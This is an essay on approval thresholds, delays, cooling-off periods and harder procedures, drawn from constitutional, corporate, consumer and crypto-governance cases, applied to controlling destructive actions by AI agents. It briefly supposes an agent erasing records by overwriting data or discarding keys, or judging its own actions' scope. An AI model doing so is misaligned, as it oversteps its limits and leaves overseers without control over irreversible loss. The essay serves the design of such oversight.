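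Colombia had much weaker rules on paper. Its constitution has no clear tiers, and it lets the constitutional court review amendments only for procedural errors. The court nevertheless stopped President Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010, and he accepted the decision. Dixon and Landau attribute the difference mainly to the Colombian court's independence. They still favor explicit tiers, because few courts would be this bold without them. In 2011 Hungary's constitutional court declined to block amendments that reduced its own powers, partly because the constitution had no eternity clause.

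The public sometimes enforces a threshold when officials will not. Paraguay's constitution says that only a constituent assembly can change how long a president serves. In 2017 the senate tried to use the ordinary procedure to allow re-election, and the lower house rejected the plan after mass protests. A clear rule probably helps, since it is easier to organize a protest about a one-term limit than about the "fundamental structure" of the state.

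However, clear rules are easier to get around. A government that cannot repeal free speech protections can still take over the media regulator and sue its critics for defamation. Dixon and Landau recommend combining a few specific rules with a broad standard that covers whatever the drafters did not foresee. A company has the same problem if its rule only mentions "deleting the production database", because an agent could destroy the same records by overwriting them or discarding the encryption key. A broader rule against making records unrecoverable would cover all three, but then somebody other than the agent should decide whether it applies.

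A supermajority also protects much less when one party holds most of the seats. In 2004 the African National Congress won 279 of the 400 seats in South Africa's National Assembly, 12 more than it needed to pass ordinary constitutional amendments alone, but 21 short of three-quarters. After the 2024 election, with the same thresholds in place, it had 159 seats and needed other parties even for a simple majority. ConstitutionNet's *Variation of amendment procedures within one constitution* similarly warns that referendums may give an ethnic minority no protection if a single group dominates the electorate.

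Dixon and Landau conclude that tiers work as a "speed bump", which seems about right. In 2007, Venezuelan voters rejected Hugo Chávez's package of constitutional changes, which included ending term limits. Two years later he held a separate vote on ending term limits and won. Some constitutions guard against this kind of temporary majority by requiring repeated votes with an election in between.

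### Shareholder votes

Company law is a closer model for AI agents than a constitution, because it deals with people who run a business on behalf of its owners. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law puts the board of directors in charge of the business. The board leaves everyday decisions to managers, who can sell a delivery van, for example, without asking the shareholders. But to sell "all or substantially all" of the company's assets, the board must pass a resolution and win the votes of a majority of the shares. Shareholders cannot start such a sale themselves.

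The two approvals serve different purposes. The directors know the business and can judge the price, while the shareholders bear the loss if the directors are careless or have been promised jobs by the buyer. The shareholders' threshold is also higher than it looks, because it is a majority of all the shares that could vote. If holders of 70% of the shares take part, the sale needs about 71% of the votes cast.

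Delaware's courts have had trouble deciding when a company is selling "substantially all" of its assets, which requires a shareholder vote. In 1974 a court let the Signal Companies sell an oil business without a vote. The business made up 26% of Signal's assets and 41% of its net worth, but brought in 15% of its revenue. The court considered the sale's size, whether it was out of the ordinary, and whether it affected the company's existence and purpose. In 1981 the same court stopped a maker of steel drums from selling a subsidiary that held 51% of the company's assets, and in 2004 it said that "substantially all" means essentially everything.

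In the Signal case, the directors decided for themselves that they didn't need a vote, and a shareholder had to sue to challenge them. An AI agent that judges whether its own action is sweeping enough to need approval is in the same position as those directors, but a lawsuit can't restore a lost database. The company should therefore have some other system classify the action before the agent takes it.

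A shareholder who owns 51% of a company can win a majority vote alone. When a company makes a deal with its controlling shareholder, it therefore often asks for approval from a majority of the other shares. An engineer's own team could likewise meet an approval requirement by itself, which is another reason to choose approvers from outside the team.

### Strategic voting under unanimity

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that requiring more votes for a conviction can make innocent defendants more likely to be convicted if jurors think about when their votes matter.

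Suppose each of 12 jurors forms a private impression of the defendant that is right 80% of the time. Guilt and innocence are equally likely to begin with, and all the jurors want to convict only if they are at least 90% sure. Under a unanimity rule, the vote of a juror who has the impression that the defendant is innocent matters only if the other eleven all vote guilty, because otherwise the defendant goes free. If those eleven all have the impression that the defendant is guilty, each of their impressions multiplies the odds of guilt by four (80% to 20%), and the juror's own impression divides the odds by four. The odds of guilt are then 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, so the juror should vote guilty.

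Every juror can reason like this, and the more of them do so, the less a guilty vote reveals. In the model they settle at a point where jurors who think the defendant is innocent vote guilty about 58% of the time. The results are worse than under a simple majority of seven, where jurors do best to vote for what they think:

| Rule | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
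| 12 of 12, if all jurors vote for what they think | About 4 in a billion | 93.1% |
| 12 of 12, strategic voting | 0.69% | 65.5% |
| 7 of 12 | 0.39% | 1.9% |

Adding jurors doesn't solve the problem. With 24 of them and a unanimity rule, the model convicts 0.77% of innocent defendants.

Peter Coughlan replied in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) that, unlike in this model, real jurors talk before they vote, and a split jury leads to a mistrial instead of an acquittal. When a split jury leads to a mistrial, a juror's vote also matters if the other eleven want to acquit, so it no longer makes sense for the juror to assume that everyone else has seen signs of guilt. Coughlan found conditions under which jurors do best to vote honestly and unanimity makes fewer errors than any other rule. Feddersen, however, says in Chen's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002) that unanimity seems to encourage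 discussion less than some people had thought.

The problem is also much smaller with few approvers. With the same figures, if one of two jurors thinks the defendant is guilty and the other disagrees, the chance of guilt is 50%, so the doubtful juror should vote to acquit. With three jurors, only one of whom has doubts, the chance is 80%, which is still too low to convict. It passes 90% only with four. In a company the effect could start with fewer approvers, because most requests are sound and a colleague's approval makes a request look safer still. It would help if approvers shared what they found before voting, and if a refusal led to an investigation, as a mistrial leads to a new trial.

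### When doing nothing is the harmful choice

A high threshold makes every action hard, including urgent ones. Albert counts about 12,000 attempts to amend the US Constitution and 27 successes, or roughly one in 440. The most recent amendment took effect in 1992. Albert calls the Constitution "constructively" unamendable, meaning that change is legally possible but politically out of reach. But under the same rules, Americans ratified four amendments between 1913 and 1920, and some people worried that the process was too easy.

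The same percentage threshold can also become harder to meet as the group grows. Dixon and Holden (2011), in *Constitutional Amendment Rules*, illustrate this with voters who each toss a coin. Under a two-thirds rule, a proposal passes half the time with three voters, 19% of the time with 12, and less than 1% of the time with 100, because the share of yes votes tends to be closer to half in larger groups. By Dixon's estimate, cited by Albert, requiring three-quarters of 13 states in 1789 was about as demanding as requiring 62% of 50 states would be today, which is 31 states instead of 38. A company that expands its list of approvers should therefore reconsider the percentage it requires.

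Even when a change passes, it will probably be small. *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* (Gilbert, 2017) gives the example of three legislators who want tax rates of 2%, 10% and 20%. The current rate is 1%. Under majority rule they could raise it to 10%, because two of them prefer that to 1%. Under unanimity they might raise it only to 2%. Such small changes are a drawback when the law is badly out of date, but an advantage if the aim is to prevent sweeping actions.

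Buchanan and Tullock's framework can accommodate much of this objection, because they also count the harm a group fails to prevent. The threshold should fall as the harm from inaction rises. The threshold for stopping an action can also differ from the threshold for starting it. A company could require three people to approve deleting its backups and let any one of them stop the deletion. If an agent is already damaging a live system, a single employee should be able to shut the agent off. The company can also put an expiry date on a risky permission, so that it ends unless someone renews it.

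Unequal thresholds don't help when acting and waiting could both do permanent harm, as with a court order to destroy records by midnight. For such cases, a company has to decide in advance which mistake would be worse and arrange substitutes for approvers who are away.

Setting the threshold extremely high can also backfire. A study of 30 national constitutions by the political scientist Donald Lutz found that countries were more likely to replace their constitutions if amendment was very easy or very hard. Employees who cannot get approval in a reasonable time may similarly look for a way around the system.

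### Protecting the threshold itself

A threshold that a simple majority can lower gives little protection against that majority. US Senate rules require a two-thirds vote to end debate on a change to the rules. In November 2013 the majority got around this by voting 52 to 48 to overturn a ruling by the presiding officer. That lowered the threshold for ending debate on most nominations from 60 votes to a simple majority.

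The usual way to protect a supermajority requirement is to require a supermajority to change it. South Africa's constitution puts its amendment procedure in the tier that is hardest to amend, and Canada requires every province to agree to a change in its amendment procedure. In Delaware, if a company's charter requires a larger vote than the law does, only that larger vote can remove the requirement.

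Drafters sometimes forget to protect the clause that gives a rule its special protection. The US Constitution protects each state's equal vote in the Senate, but does not expressly protect the clause that does so. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Article V*, it is unclear whether an ordinary amendment could delete that clause first. The legal scholar George Mader, cited in *Article Five of the United States Constitution*, thinks that it could, and that a second amendment could then take away a state's equal vote.

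A self-protecting threshold is dangerous if it is easy to introduce, because a narrow majority could use it to lock in its preferences before losing power. The California measure that the court removed in 2024 would have raised some approval thresholds, according to Orrick's *California Supreme Court Blocks Sweeping Measure to Limit State and Local Authority* (2024). A fairer rule is to require as large a majority to introduce a threshold as the threshold will later require.

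Buchanan and Tullock saw that choosing a decision rule leads to a regress, since a group needs a rule for choosing its rules, and another for choosing that one. They set the problem aside by assuming that everyone agrees at the start. A company can avoid the problem more easily, because its board can adopt the rule and prevent the engineers and administrators bound by it from changing it.

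## Cooling-off periods and delays before execution

With a waiting period, one person can make the decision alone, but it takes effect only later. If the company in the running example delays the engineer's deletion by a day, the engineer gets a cooling-off period in which to reconsider. The delay is also a timelock if colleagues learn of the order in time to object.

It also matters whether the delay comes before the action or after it. A wait beforehand leaves everything as it is until the time is up, while a right to cancel lets the action go ahead, and the person must then act to undo it. The law sometimes accepts either. According to the European Parliament's summary of the EU mortgage directive, borrowers must have at least seven days, either to reflect before the contract or to withdraw from it afterwards. Nobody can withdraw from a deletion once the backups are gone, but the company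 could create a right to cancel by hiding the data for a week before erasing them.

### Handgun waiting periods

The best evidence on cooling off comes from American laws that make handgun buyers wait, typically for two to seven days, before they can take the gun home. The wait is meant to give anger and despair time to pass. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) cites a finding that domestic violence rises by 10% after the local football team loses a game it was expected to win.

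Researchers collected every change in state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. They then compared changes in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with changes over the same years in other states. This method, *difference-in-differences*, controls for nationwide trends and fixed differences between states. Waiting periods were associated with 17% fewer gun homicides, or about 36 fewer a year in an average state. They were also associated with 7–11% fewer gun suicides, but that result did not hold when the researchers allowed each state its own long-term trend.

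States choose when to pass such laws, and they may do so when other things are changing. The researchers also looked at the Brady Act, a federal law that forced 19 states to adopt a five-day wait between 1994 and 1998. Gun homicides again fell by an estimated 17%, and gun suicides fell by 6%. Killings by other means did not rise significantly, so people who had to wait for a gun apparently did not turn to other weapons.

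It is harder to tell whether the delay works by letting buyers cool off or by giving officials time to check them. The Brady Act also required background checks, and the researchers adjusted for these, but their estimate of the checks' effect varied from one model to another. Giffords, a gun-control advocacy group, points out that more than 3,500 people a year get guns they are not allowed to have because a federal check takes longer than three business days. A longer wait would stop some of them even if no buyer had second thoughts.

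Researchers still disagree about whether waiting periods reduce homicide. Guns & Ammo (2020) quotes a study of deaths from 1990 to 2013 that found "no consistent statistically significant relationship" between handgun delays and homicides. Salon's *States that implemented gun control laws after Sandy Hook shooting had lower homicide rates* (2021) reports a study that found less violence in states with delays after the 2012 school shooting. The research organization RAND, which reviews the literature as a whole, found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides and total homicides, according to its *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020). RAND (2026) has since published the last scheduled edition of its review, which covers 207 studies. According to We Are The Mighty's *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*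 (2026), waiting periods are among the few policies with measurable effects in that edition.

More studies now support an effect on suicide, though their estimates vary widely. Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*, used county records from 1959 to 2019 and found that adopting a waiting period cut firearm suicides by 12%, with larger reductions for longer waits. Some of their other results are hard to accept. They estimate a fall of 14.4 deaths per 100,000 among white people but only 0.92 in the whole population, which is implausible because most Americans are white. They also found that when states repealed their waiting periods, firearm suicides rose by 4.5% while suicides by other methods rose by 12.6%. Quicker access to guns can't explain the larger rise in other methods, so something else was probably increasing suicides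 in those states.

ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, a summary from a social science data archive, describes a more modest estimate by Arnold and Priestley (2025) of about 5% fewer gun suicides and 2% fewer suicides overall. Guns account for just over half of American suicides, so the overall fall would have been a little over 2.5% if nobody had switched to another method. Most of the people whom the delay kept from gun suicide therefore seem to have survived. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period, probably because people closer to the border could cross it to avoid the wait. A company's delay will have the same weakness if the engineer can run the deletion at once from another account.

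A short wait also offers no protection in crises that come after it ends. *Handgun ownership and suicide in California* (2020) followed 26.3 million adults, nearly 700,000 of whom acquired their first handgun during the study. The new owners' risk of firearm suicide was highest immediately after they got the gun, even though California makes buyers wait ten days. But 52% of their firearm suicides happened more than a year after they got it.

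The main argument against these laws is that somebody under threat may need a gun immediately. Giffords cites a 2026 study by Swanson and colleagues of nearly a million first-time buyers in California, which found that no buyer, and nobody living with one, died by homicide during the ten-day wait. This is only partly reassuring, because at a typical American homicide rate of about 6 per 100,000 a year, we would expect only one or two killings among a million people in ten days. The study makes it unlikely that these buyers were in much more danger than other people, but it can't rule out a somewhat higher risk. Minnesota has a 30-day waiting period, but a police chief or sheriff can waive part of it if someone in the buyer's household faces a threat to their life.

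### Rights to cancel a purchase

Consumer law mostly relies on a right to cancel. Since the early 1970s, a US federal rule has given people three days to back out of most purchases from door-to-door sellers. Its supporters thought customers bought things they did not want just to get a persistent salesman out of the house, and changed their minds once he had gone.

Very few buyers use a cooling-off period to cancel a purchase. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) reports a survey of businesses that must offer one, mainly home improvement contractors. Of the 155 that said they gave customers the required notice, 35% said that buyers never cancelled and another 29% said that fewer than 1% did. In a 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers, none reported using the federal cooling-off rule.

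This evidence has limits. Only about one in ten of the businesses Sovern's team called agreed to answer, and few of the consumers in 1981 were unhappy with what they had bought. About 82% of those consumers received the goods after the three days were over, so they had little chance to discover a problem in time to cancel. Sovern also suggested in Marketplace's *cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024) that sellers may offer better deals because they know buyers can cancel, though that gives sellers little incentive when hardly anyone does.

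Telling people in person about their right to cancel helps. Among sellers who only handed over the written notice, 53% said that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right aloud. One seller said they avoided the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation".

A compulsory wait before the sale seems to work better. In 2015 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) began requiring car dealers to give customers more information and then wait two days before selling them GAP insurance. This optional extra covers the gap between a car's price and what an ordinary insurer would pay after a total loss. The FCA's later report, *An evaluation of our guaranteed asset protection insurance intervention*, found that sales were 16–23% lower than they would otherwise have been and that shopping around more than doubled, according to Asset Finance International's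 *FCA intervention hits GAP sales by up to 23%*. The FCA had expected sales to fall by 32.5%.

The insurance rule combined the wait with new information, and some dealers stopped selling the product, so the delay alone does not explain the result. Still, a wait can be expected to do more than a right to cancel, because a customer who forgets about the insurance, or can't be bothered to act, ends up without it under the wait but keeps it under the right to cancel. For the same reason, the engineer's deletion order should lapse after a day unless the engineer confirms it. If such orders went ahead unless the engineer cancelled them, most would probably go through without a second look.

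*Cooling-off periods in Victoria*, from the Australian state agency Consumer Affairs Victoria, suggests using cooling-off periods where people decide under pressure, where they are likely to change their minds or learn something new within the time allowed, and where delay does little harm. An engineer who is furious with the company meets the first condition, but one who has confused two databases will still be confused the next day unless something prompts them to check again.

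### Reflection before an assisted death

Delay does far more harm to someone who is dying in pain. Canada's 2016 law on medical assistance in dying required ten clear days between a patient's written request and the procedure. Two clinicians could shorten the wait if they thought the patient would soon die or lose the capacity to consent. In March 2021 Parliament removed the wait for people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable.

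Supporters of the change argued that most patients had made up their minds long before signing the form, so the ten days only prolonged their suffering. Some patients had refused pain relief for fear of losing the capacity to give final consent. Opponents, including disability organizations, replied that a wish to die can fade with better care, and that without a minimum wait a person could ask to die and be dead the same day. A committee that reviews these deaths for Ontario's chief coroner has since examined cases of same-day death.

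In 2019, when the wait still applied, about 4% of people who made a written request withdrew it, and about 15% died before they could have the procedure. These figures don't show how much the wait contributed to either outcome, because some people would have withdrawn without it and many would have died before the procedure anyway.

The 2021 law also set a minimum of 90 days for people whose natural death is not reasonably foreseeable. Clinicians are meant to use that period to assess the patient and explore what else might relieve the suffering, so its usefulness doesn't depend on the patient having second thoughts unprompted. Some American states have shortened their waits too. California cut the time between a patient's two spoken requests from 15 days to 48 hours in 2022. In Oregon, patients take the drugs themselves, so they can keep reconsidering after the formal waits have ended. About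 a third of those who receive a prescription never use it, though some of them die of their illness first.

### Time for other people to notice

The value of a delay meant to let others step in depends on who is watching. Suppose the watchers have a 5% chance each hour of noticing a pending wrongful action. The probability that they miss it for 24 hours is 0.95²⁴, or about 29%, so a 24-hour delay lets them catch about 71% of such actions. If nobody is watching, making the delay longer doesn't help.

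The calculation treats every hour as a fresh chance, which is too optimistic. Some bad actions look so ordinary that the watchers would not recognize them however long they had. If that is true of 30% of them, the results are much worse:

| Delay | Caught if watchers could recognize every bad action | Caught if 30% are unrecognizable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5% | 3.5% |
| 8 hours | 34% | 24% |
| 24 hours | 71% | 50% |
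| 72 hours | 98% | 68% |
| 1 week | 99.98% | 70% |

Beyond three days, a longer delay adds almost nothing, and the company would do better to explain pending deletions more clearly. If people only look during an eight-hour working day, a 24-hour delay catches 34% instead of 71%, and if a saboteur orders a deletion on a Friday evening, there may be no one watching. The watchers also need the power to cancel, or at least a quick way to reach someone who can.

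Good actions have to wait as well. Suppose that one request in 100 is bad, that holding up a good one costs one unit of harm an hour, and that a bad one does H units if nobody stops it. With a delay of T hours, the average cost per request is

0.99 × T + 0.01 × H × 0.95ᵀ

If the harm, H, is below about 1,900, the best delay is zero. The best delay is about 32 hours when H is 10,000 and about 77 hours when H is 100,000. Above about 1,900, each tenfold increase in H adds only about 45 hours, because the watchers make most of their catches early.

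This assumes that every hour of waiting costs the same, but in an emergency the harm may grow quickly. Changes to Compound, a lending program on Ethereum, take effect only after its token holders vote for them and a two-day timelock has passed. In September 2021 one of these changes introduced a bug that let some users claim far too much money, putting about $80 million at risk. Nobody caught the bug during the timelock, and the fix had to go through the same process, which took about a week. Meanwhile, someone used a public function that exposed more than $60 million of additional tokens to the bug. A separate power to pause payments immediately would have prevented much of the loss.

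### Holding a suspicious payment

Banks use the same delay for both purposes, because fraudsters often keep their victims on the phone and tell them to hurry. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Before that, they generally had to complete payments by the end of the next business day. The bank can use the time to contact the customer or the police, and it must cover any interest or charges that the delay causes. American brokerage firms can hold withdrawals by older or vulnerable customers for up to 55 business days in some cases.

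Since October 2025, Singapore's major retail banks have held for 24 hours, or rejected, digital transfers that would take out more than half the balance of an account with at least S$50,000. The rule depends on the size of the transfer, so it applies even when nothing else looks suspicious. Some people have proposed similar delays for payments by AI agents.

A day's wait may not be enough for a victim who trusts the fraudster completely and will confirm the payment the next day. Since July 2025, Singapore's police have therefore been able to order banks to restrict a suspected victim's account for 30 days at a time, even if the victim objects. This gives the police a temporary veto, which is much more intrusive than a pause, but it may be the only thing that helps when the person giving the order has been deceived.

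### Passing an amendment twice

Several countries require an election partway through the process of changing their constitutions. In Sweden, parliament must normally pass the same text twice, with a general election in between, and a simple majority is enough each time. The delay gives members time to reconsider and, more importantly, lets voters replace them. A government that wants to change the constitution to weaken the courts must announce its plan before an election and still have a majority afterwards.

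Requiring an election between two legislative votes on an amendment protects well against a passing majority but poorly against a lasting one, which can win again. Voters also weigh many issues at once, so they may re-elect a government despite disliking its amendment. And the public has to know that an amendment is pending. Iowa requires two successive legislatures to approve an amendment before it goes to the voters, and officials must publish the text before the election in between. In 2018 they failed to publish a gun-rights amendment, so lawmakers had to start again in 2019, and voters did not approve it until 2022.

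Finland's parliament can skip the delay on a constitutional amendment if a large enough majority agrees. Ordinarily a simple majority votes to leave the amendment until after the next election, and the new parliament must then pass it by two-thirds. But if five-sixths of those voting declare the matter urgent, the existing parliament can pass it by two-thirds straight away. An amendment with such wide support is less likely to be one party trying to entrench itself, so there is less need to ask the voters first.

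### Beanstalk and Arbitrum

Beanstalk, an Ethereum program that issued a currency meant to be worth one dollar, let people who deposited money in it vote on changes. A vote normally lasted about a week, but in an emergency, two-thirds of the votes could put a proposal into effect as soon as it was a day old.

On April 16, 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's funds to themselves, alongside another to donate money to Ukraine. A day later, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion in *flash loans*, which must be repaid within the same transaction. Depositing this money gave them more than two-thirds of the votes. They then passed the proposal, took Beanstalk's funds and repaid the loans, all in one transaction lasting seconds. Beanstalk lost about $180 million, of which the attacker kept roughly $76 million.

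Beanstalk's one-day delay forced the attacker to publish the proposal in advance, and anyone who had understood it could have withdrawn their deposit. But during that day the proposal had little support and seemed to pose no danger. The votes that made it dangerous appeared only once the wait was over. Beanstalk's delay came between proposal and approval, whereas a timelock comes between approval and execution. If Beanstalk had required the two-thirds majority to last for even an hour, the attacker could not have used a flash loan, because the loan would have had to be repaid first. Counting only votes that people held before the proposal appeared would also have ruled out a flash loan.

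Arbitrum, a network that handles transactions for Ethereum more cheaply, requires more people to approve an action when there is no delay. The constitution it adopted in 2023 created an elected Security Council of 12 members. Seven of them could approve a routine upgrade, which then had to wait about 13 days in total so that users who disliked it could withdraw their money. In an emergency, nine members could act without delay, but the council had to explain its action publicly afterwards.

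If each member had an independent 10% chance of being under an attacker's control, the chance of the attacker controlling at least seven would be about 1 in 20,000, and at least nine about 1 in 6 million. Requiring nine signatures instead of seven would therefore cut the risk by a factor of about 300. If watchers had a 5% chance each hour of noticing something wrong, a delay would have to last about 111 hours to cut the risk by the same factor.

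But extra signatures and extra time protect against different failures. If all 12 members rely on one web page and thieves have altered it, as happened to Bybit's signers, nine signatures are no better than seven. A delay gives somebody using different software a chance to see what the members actually signed. Requiring two more signatures can stop a bad upgrade that no outsider would have read, if the additional members check it carefully. An emergency route skips the delay, so outsiders have no chance to catch a problem before execution, and on Arbitrum the members who want to use that route also decide whether there is an emergency.

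## When a harder procedure is better than a ban

Extra signatures, larger majorities and delays make it more work to get an action approved, so people who don't want it very much give up. Matthew Stephenson, a law professor at Harvard, argued in *The Price of Public Action* (2008) that this effect can make a harder procedure better than either permission or a ban, even if nobody ever spots a mistake. He was writing about courts and legislatures, but the argument applies to anyone who has to rule on requests without being able to judge their value.

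### Effort as evidence of value

Stephenson imagines a court reviewing a law that regulates internet providers. The law might protect national security, but it would also intrude on privacy, which the constitution protects. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The court should uphold the law only if the good it does outweighs the harm. Even rights that sound absolute involve some weighing, because judges have to decide how far they reach.
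2. The court can judge the harm to privacy fairly well, but not the benefit to security. Asking doesn't help much, since the government will exaggerate the benefit and its opponents will play it down.
3. The legislature knows more about the benefit, because its staff, voters and interest groups keep it informed. But it cares too little about privacy, so it may pass the law even when the harm is greater.
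4. Passing a law takes time, staff and political favors that legislators could use for something else.
5. If the court makes laws of this kind harder to pass, legislators will drop the ones they value only a little. The laws they still pass are more likely to do enough good to justify the harm.

The court therefore learns about a law's value from the effort legislators put into it, which is harder to fake than a speech. Similarly, contract law usually makes a person who breaks a contract pay damages, so the court needn't work out whether breaking it was worthwhile. The same reasoning supports making governments pay for land they take. If a judge can't tell what a new road is worth, the judge can require the government to pay the owners the market price and see whether it still wants the land.

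Courts can make legislating harder by refusing to uphold a law unless legislators have held hearings, compiled evidence or drafted it more precisely. Stephenson includes clear-statement rules among these burdens. Suppose a bill's vague wording would allow the government to monitor internet traffic. If the court will accept monitoring only when the law explicitly allows it, supporters have to write a new clause, which gives opponents another chance to obstruct the bill and allies another chance to demand something in return. Unlike Congress, the engineer in the running example can be explicit with almost no effort, by typing "delete the backups", so a clear-statement rule will not discourage a request that the engineer cares little about.

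### Three requests

Suppose three people want to make requests worth 2, 8 and 15 to them. Each request puts a burden of 1 on the person making it and harms other people by 5. Whoever sets the rule knows about the harm but can't tell the three requests apart. A harder procedure raises the burden to 6, so the person whose request is worth 2 drops out.

| Rule | Requests that go ahead | Total benefit minus all costs |
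|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 2, 8 and 15 | 7 |
| Ban everything | None | 0 |
| Harder procedure, if 1 of the extra 5 is a loss to society | 8 and 15 | 9 |
| Harder procedure, if all of the extra 5 is a loss to society | 8 and 15 | 1 |
| A judge who knows what each request is worth | 8 and 15 | 11 |

The extra cost is a loss to society if it uses up something valuable, such as working hours, but mostly not if it moves money from the requester to the people harmed. Here the procedure is better than a ban even if all of the extra 5 is a loss, but it is better than plain permission only if less than 2 of the 5 is.

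A smaller burden would do better in this example. An extra burden of 1.5 is enough to stop the first request, and the total would be 8 even if the whole burden were wasted. An extra burden of 8 would also stop the second request, which does more good than harm. A company will rarely know the figures this well, but it should still look for the smallest burden that discourages the requests it worries about.

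Stephenson gives a stranger example, in which a court deters less valuable laws by being unpredictable. A state legislature must spend 3 units of effort to pass a law. The law would do 5 units of harm to trade between states, but the legislature ignores that harm. There is a 20% chance that the law is worth 10 to the state and an 80% chance that it is worth only 4, and the legislature knows which. If the court always upholds such laws, the average gain, counting the harm to trade but not the legislature's effort, is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2. If the court strikes down one in four at random, a law worth 4 brings the state only 3 on average, which no longer exceeds the effort of passing it. The legislature then passes only the laws worth 10, and the average gain rises to 0.2 × 0.75 × 5 = 0.75.

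The court then has to strike down a quarter of these laws although it knows that all of them are good. If it relents, the legislature will start passing bad ones again. Few judges could keep this up, and a company that refused sound requests by lottery would soon anger its engineers. Ordinary procedures create a milder temptation to relent, because when nearly every request is justified, managers may conclude that the procedure is pointless and abolish it. Stephenson warns that people underrate a procedure if they look only at the requests that were made, since it may have discouraged others.

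### Resistance norms and second looks

Other legal scholars had already questioned whether courts must treat every government action as either valid or forbidden. Young (2000), in *Constitutional Avoidance, Resistance Norms, and the Preservation of Judicial Review*, used the term *resistance norms* for constitutional principles that lack a "line in the sand" quality. How easily the government can overcome them depends on the strength of its interest, the institutional support for the action and how clearly the legislature has spoken.

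*The Pros and Cons of Politically Reversible "Semisubstantive" Constitutional Rules* (Coenen 2009) defends a related group of *second-look rules*. Under these rules, a court strikes down a law partly because of the way the legislature made it, and the legislature can pass the same law again if it corrects the fault. Coenen sorts the rules by whether the fault lies in how, why or when the legislature acted, or in who made the decision.

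In 1988, for example, the US Supreme Court overturned the death sentence of an Oklahoma man who had committed murder at 15. Four justices thought the constitution forbade executing anyone who was so young at the time of the crime, and three disagreed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor cast the deciding vote on the narrower ground that Oklahoma's legislature had never directly chosen to allow such executions. One law provided for the death penalty and another let courts try some juveniles as adults, and together they made him eligible for execution. A company's permissions can combine in the same way, letting an agent delete backups although nobody decided that it should be able to.

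Coenen values second looks mainly because they make legislators pay attention to what they are about to damage. Stephenson's argument doesn't depend on anyone thinking harder, since a harder procedure can discourage weak requests even from people who have already made up their minds.

A second look may amount to a ban in practice. Tushnet (2001), in *Subconstitutional Constitutional Law*, points out that rulings that seem provisional often prove final, and that courts may use them to avoid criticism for taking a choice away from legislators. In a 1992 case about sales tax on mail-order goods, the Supreme Court said Congress could let states make distant sellers collect the tax. Congress never did, and the Court overruled the decision in 2018. Coenen sees some merit in this inertia, because it is easier to block a law than to pass one, and a law that few people badly want will probably not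 be passed again.

A company can tell whether its rule is a harder procedure or a ban by checking what happens to good requests. If engineers can't get a deletion approved even when a court has ordered it or a business is closing, the company has in effect banned deletion while still making engineers file requests.

### Undervaluing an interest and being hostile to it

Stephenson's argument depends on four conditions, and he claims only that they hold often enough to matter. The most important is that the requester is more eager when the action's real benefit is greater, even if the requester is always somewhat too eager. This condition holds for people who undervalue the interest the rule protects, but not for people hostile to that interest.

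California's prisons used to separate new inmates by race for up to 60 days, and officials defended this as a way to prevent violence. Stephenson thinks they probably gave too little weight to the prisoners' dignity. Southern legislatures that passed segregation laws, by contrast, wanted to humiliate and subordinate Black Americans. Evidence that segregation did more damage than people had thought would have made the prison officials like their policy less and the segregationists like theirs more.

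A hostile requester's willingness to take trouble is no evidence that the request has merit, and may be evidence against it. Suppose three saboteurs also value their requests at 2, 8 and 15, but only because the requests would do damage of 4, 16 and 30. The harder procedure again stops only the first. The average harm of the requests that go ahead rises from about 17 to 23, because the more determined saboteurs have the more harmful plans. If we give no weight to the saboteurs' satisfaction and count 1 of the extra cost as a loss to society, the total is −50. A ban gives 0, so it is clearly better.

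A real company will face a mixture of saboteurs and honest requesters. With these figures, the procedure is better than a ban if saboteurs make up less than about 15% of the people who want to make a request. That limit would be much lower if one act of sabotage could destroy the business.

The company can't tell who is a saboteur, so it has to apply this test to types of action. It should ask who would still want to take an action if doing so required a lot of trouble. People who would still want to delete old backups mostly have a business reason, but those who would still want to secretly copy every customer's password are mostly thieves, so a ban makes more sense for copying passwords.

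Some people request a grave action without hostile intent but for reasons unrelated to any real benefit. A manager might want a database deleted only because a rival built it. A harder procedure will reduce the number of such requests, but the ones that remain will be no better than the ones it stops.

### What the requester knows and pays

The second condition is that the requester knows more than the approver about what the action would achieve, and the approver knows roughly which way requesters tend to err. From many past requests, a company may well know that engineers with a cost target undervalue old records, but not whether a particular database matters. If the approver can easily find out, Stephenson's argument gives no reason to rely on a harder procedure. Looking up what a command would delete takes a few minutes and is much more informative than the engineer's determination to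 get approval.

This condition fails completely when the engineer has mistaken the live database for a test copy. The engineer may be willing to fill in forms and wait a day, because deleting a test copy would be useful.

The third condition is that the procedure must burden the requester much more than it burdens everyone else. Stephenson considers what legislators would otherwise have done with their time. Society loses little if they would have spent it on leisure or small favors for voters, but a good deal if they would have supervised existing programs or passed other useful laws. Coenen reports the same complaint about courts that demand a detailed record from Congress, and answers that courts do so only when a law raises especially sensitive constitutional issues.

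Companies will often find this condition hard to meet because they pay for their engineers' time. An hour of filling in forms costs the company an hour's wages and may hardly bother the engineer. Charging the team's budget for the deletion is better because the money stays in the company.

Another easy method is to take away part of the reward. Stephenson's example is a law that closes shops on Sundays, which politicians may support partly so they can boast to religious voters. A court could uphold the law on the condition that they don't boast about it. The law would keep its other benefits but be less attractive to politicians who only wanted the credit. A company could decide that savings from deleting backups don't count toward a team's cost target. This would cost almost nothing and would directly weaken the motive that leads engineers to undervalue the records.

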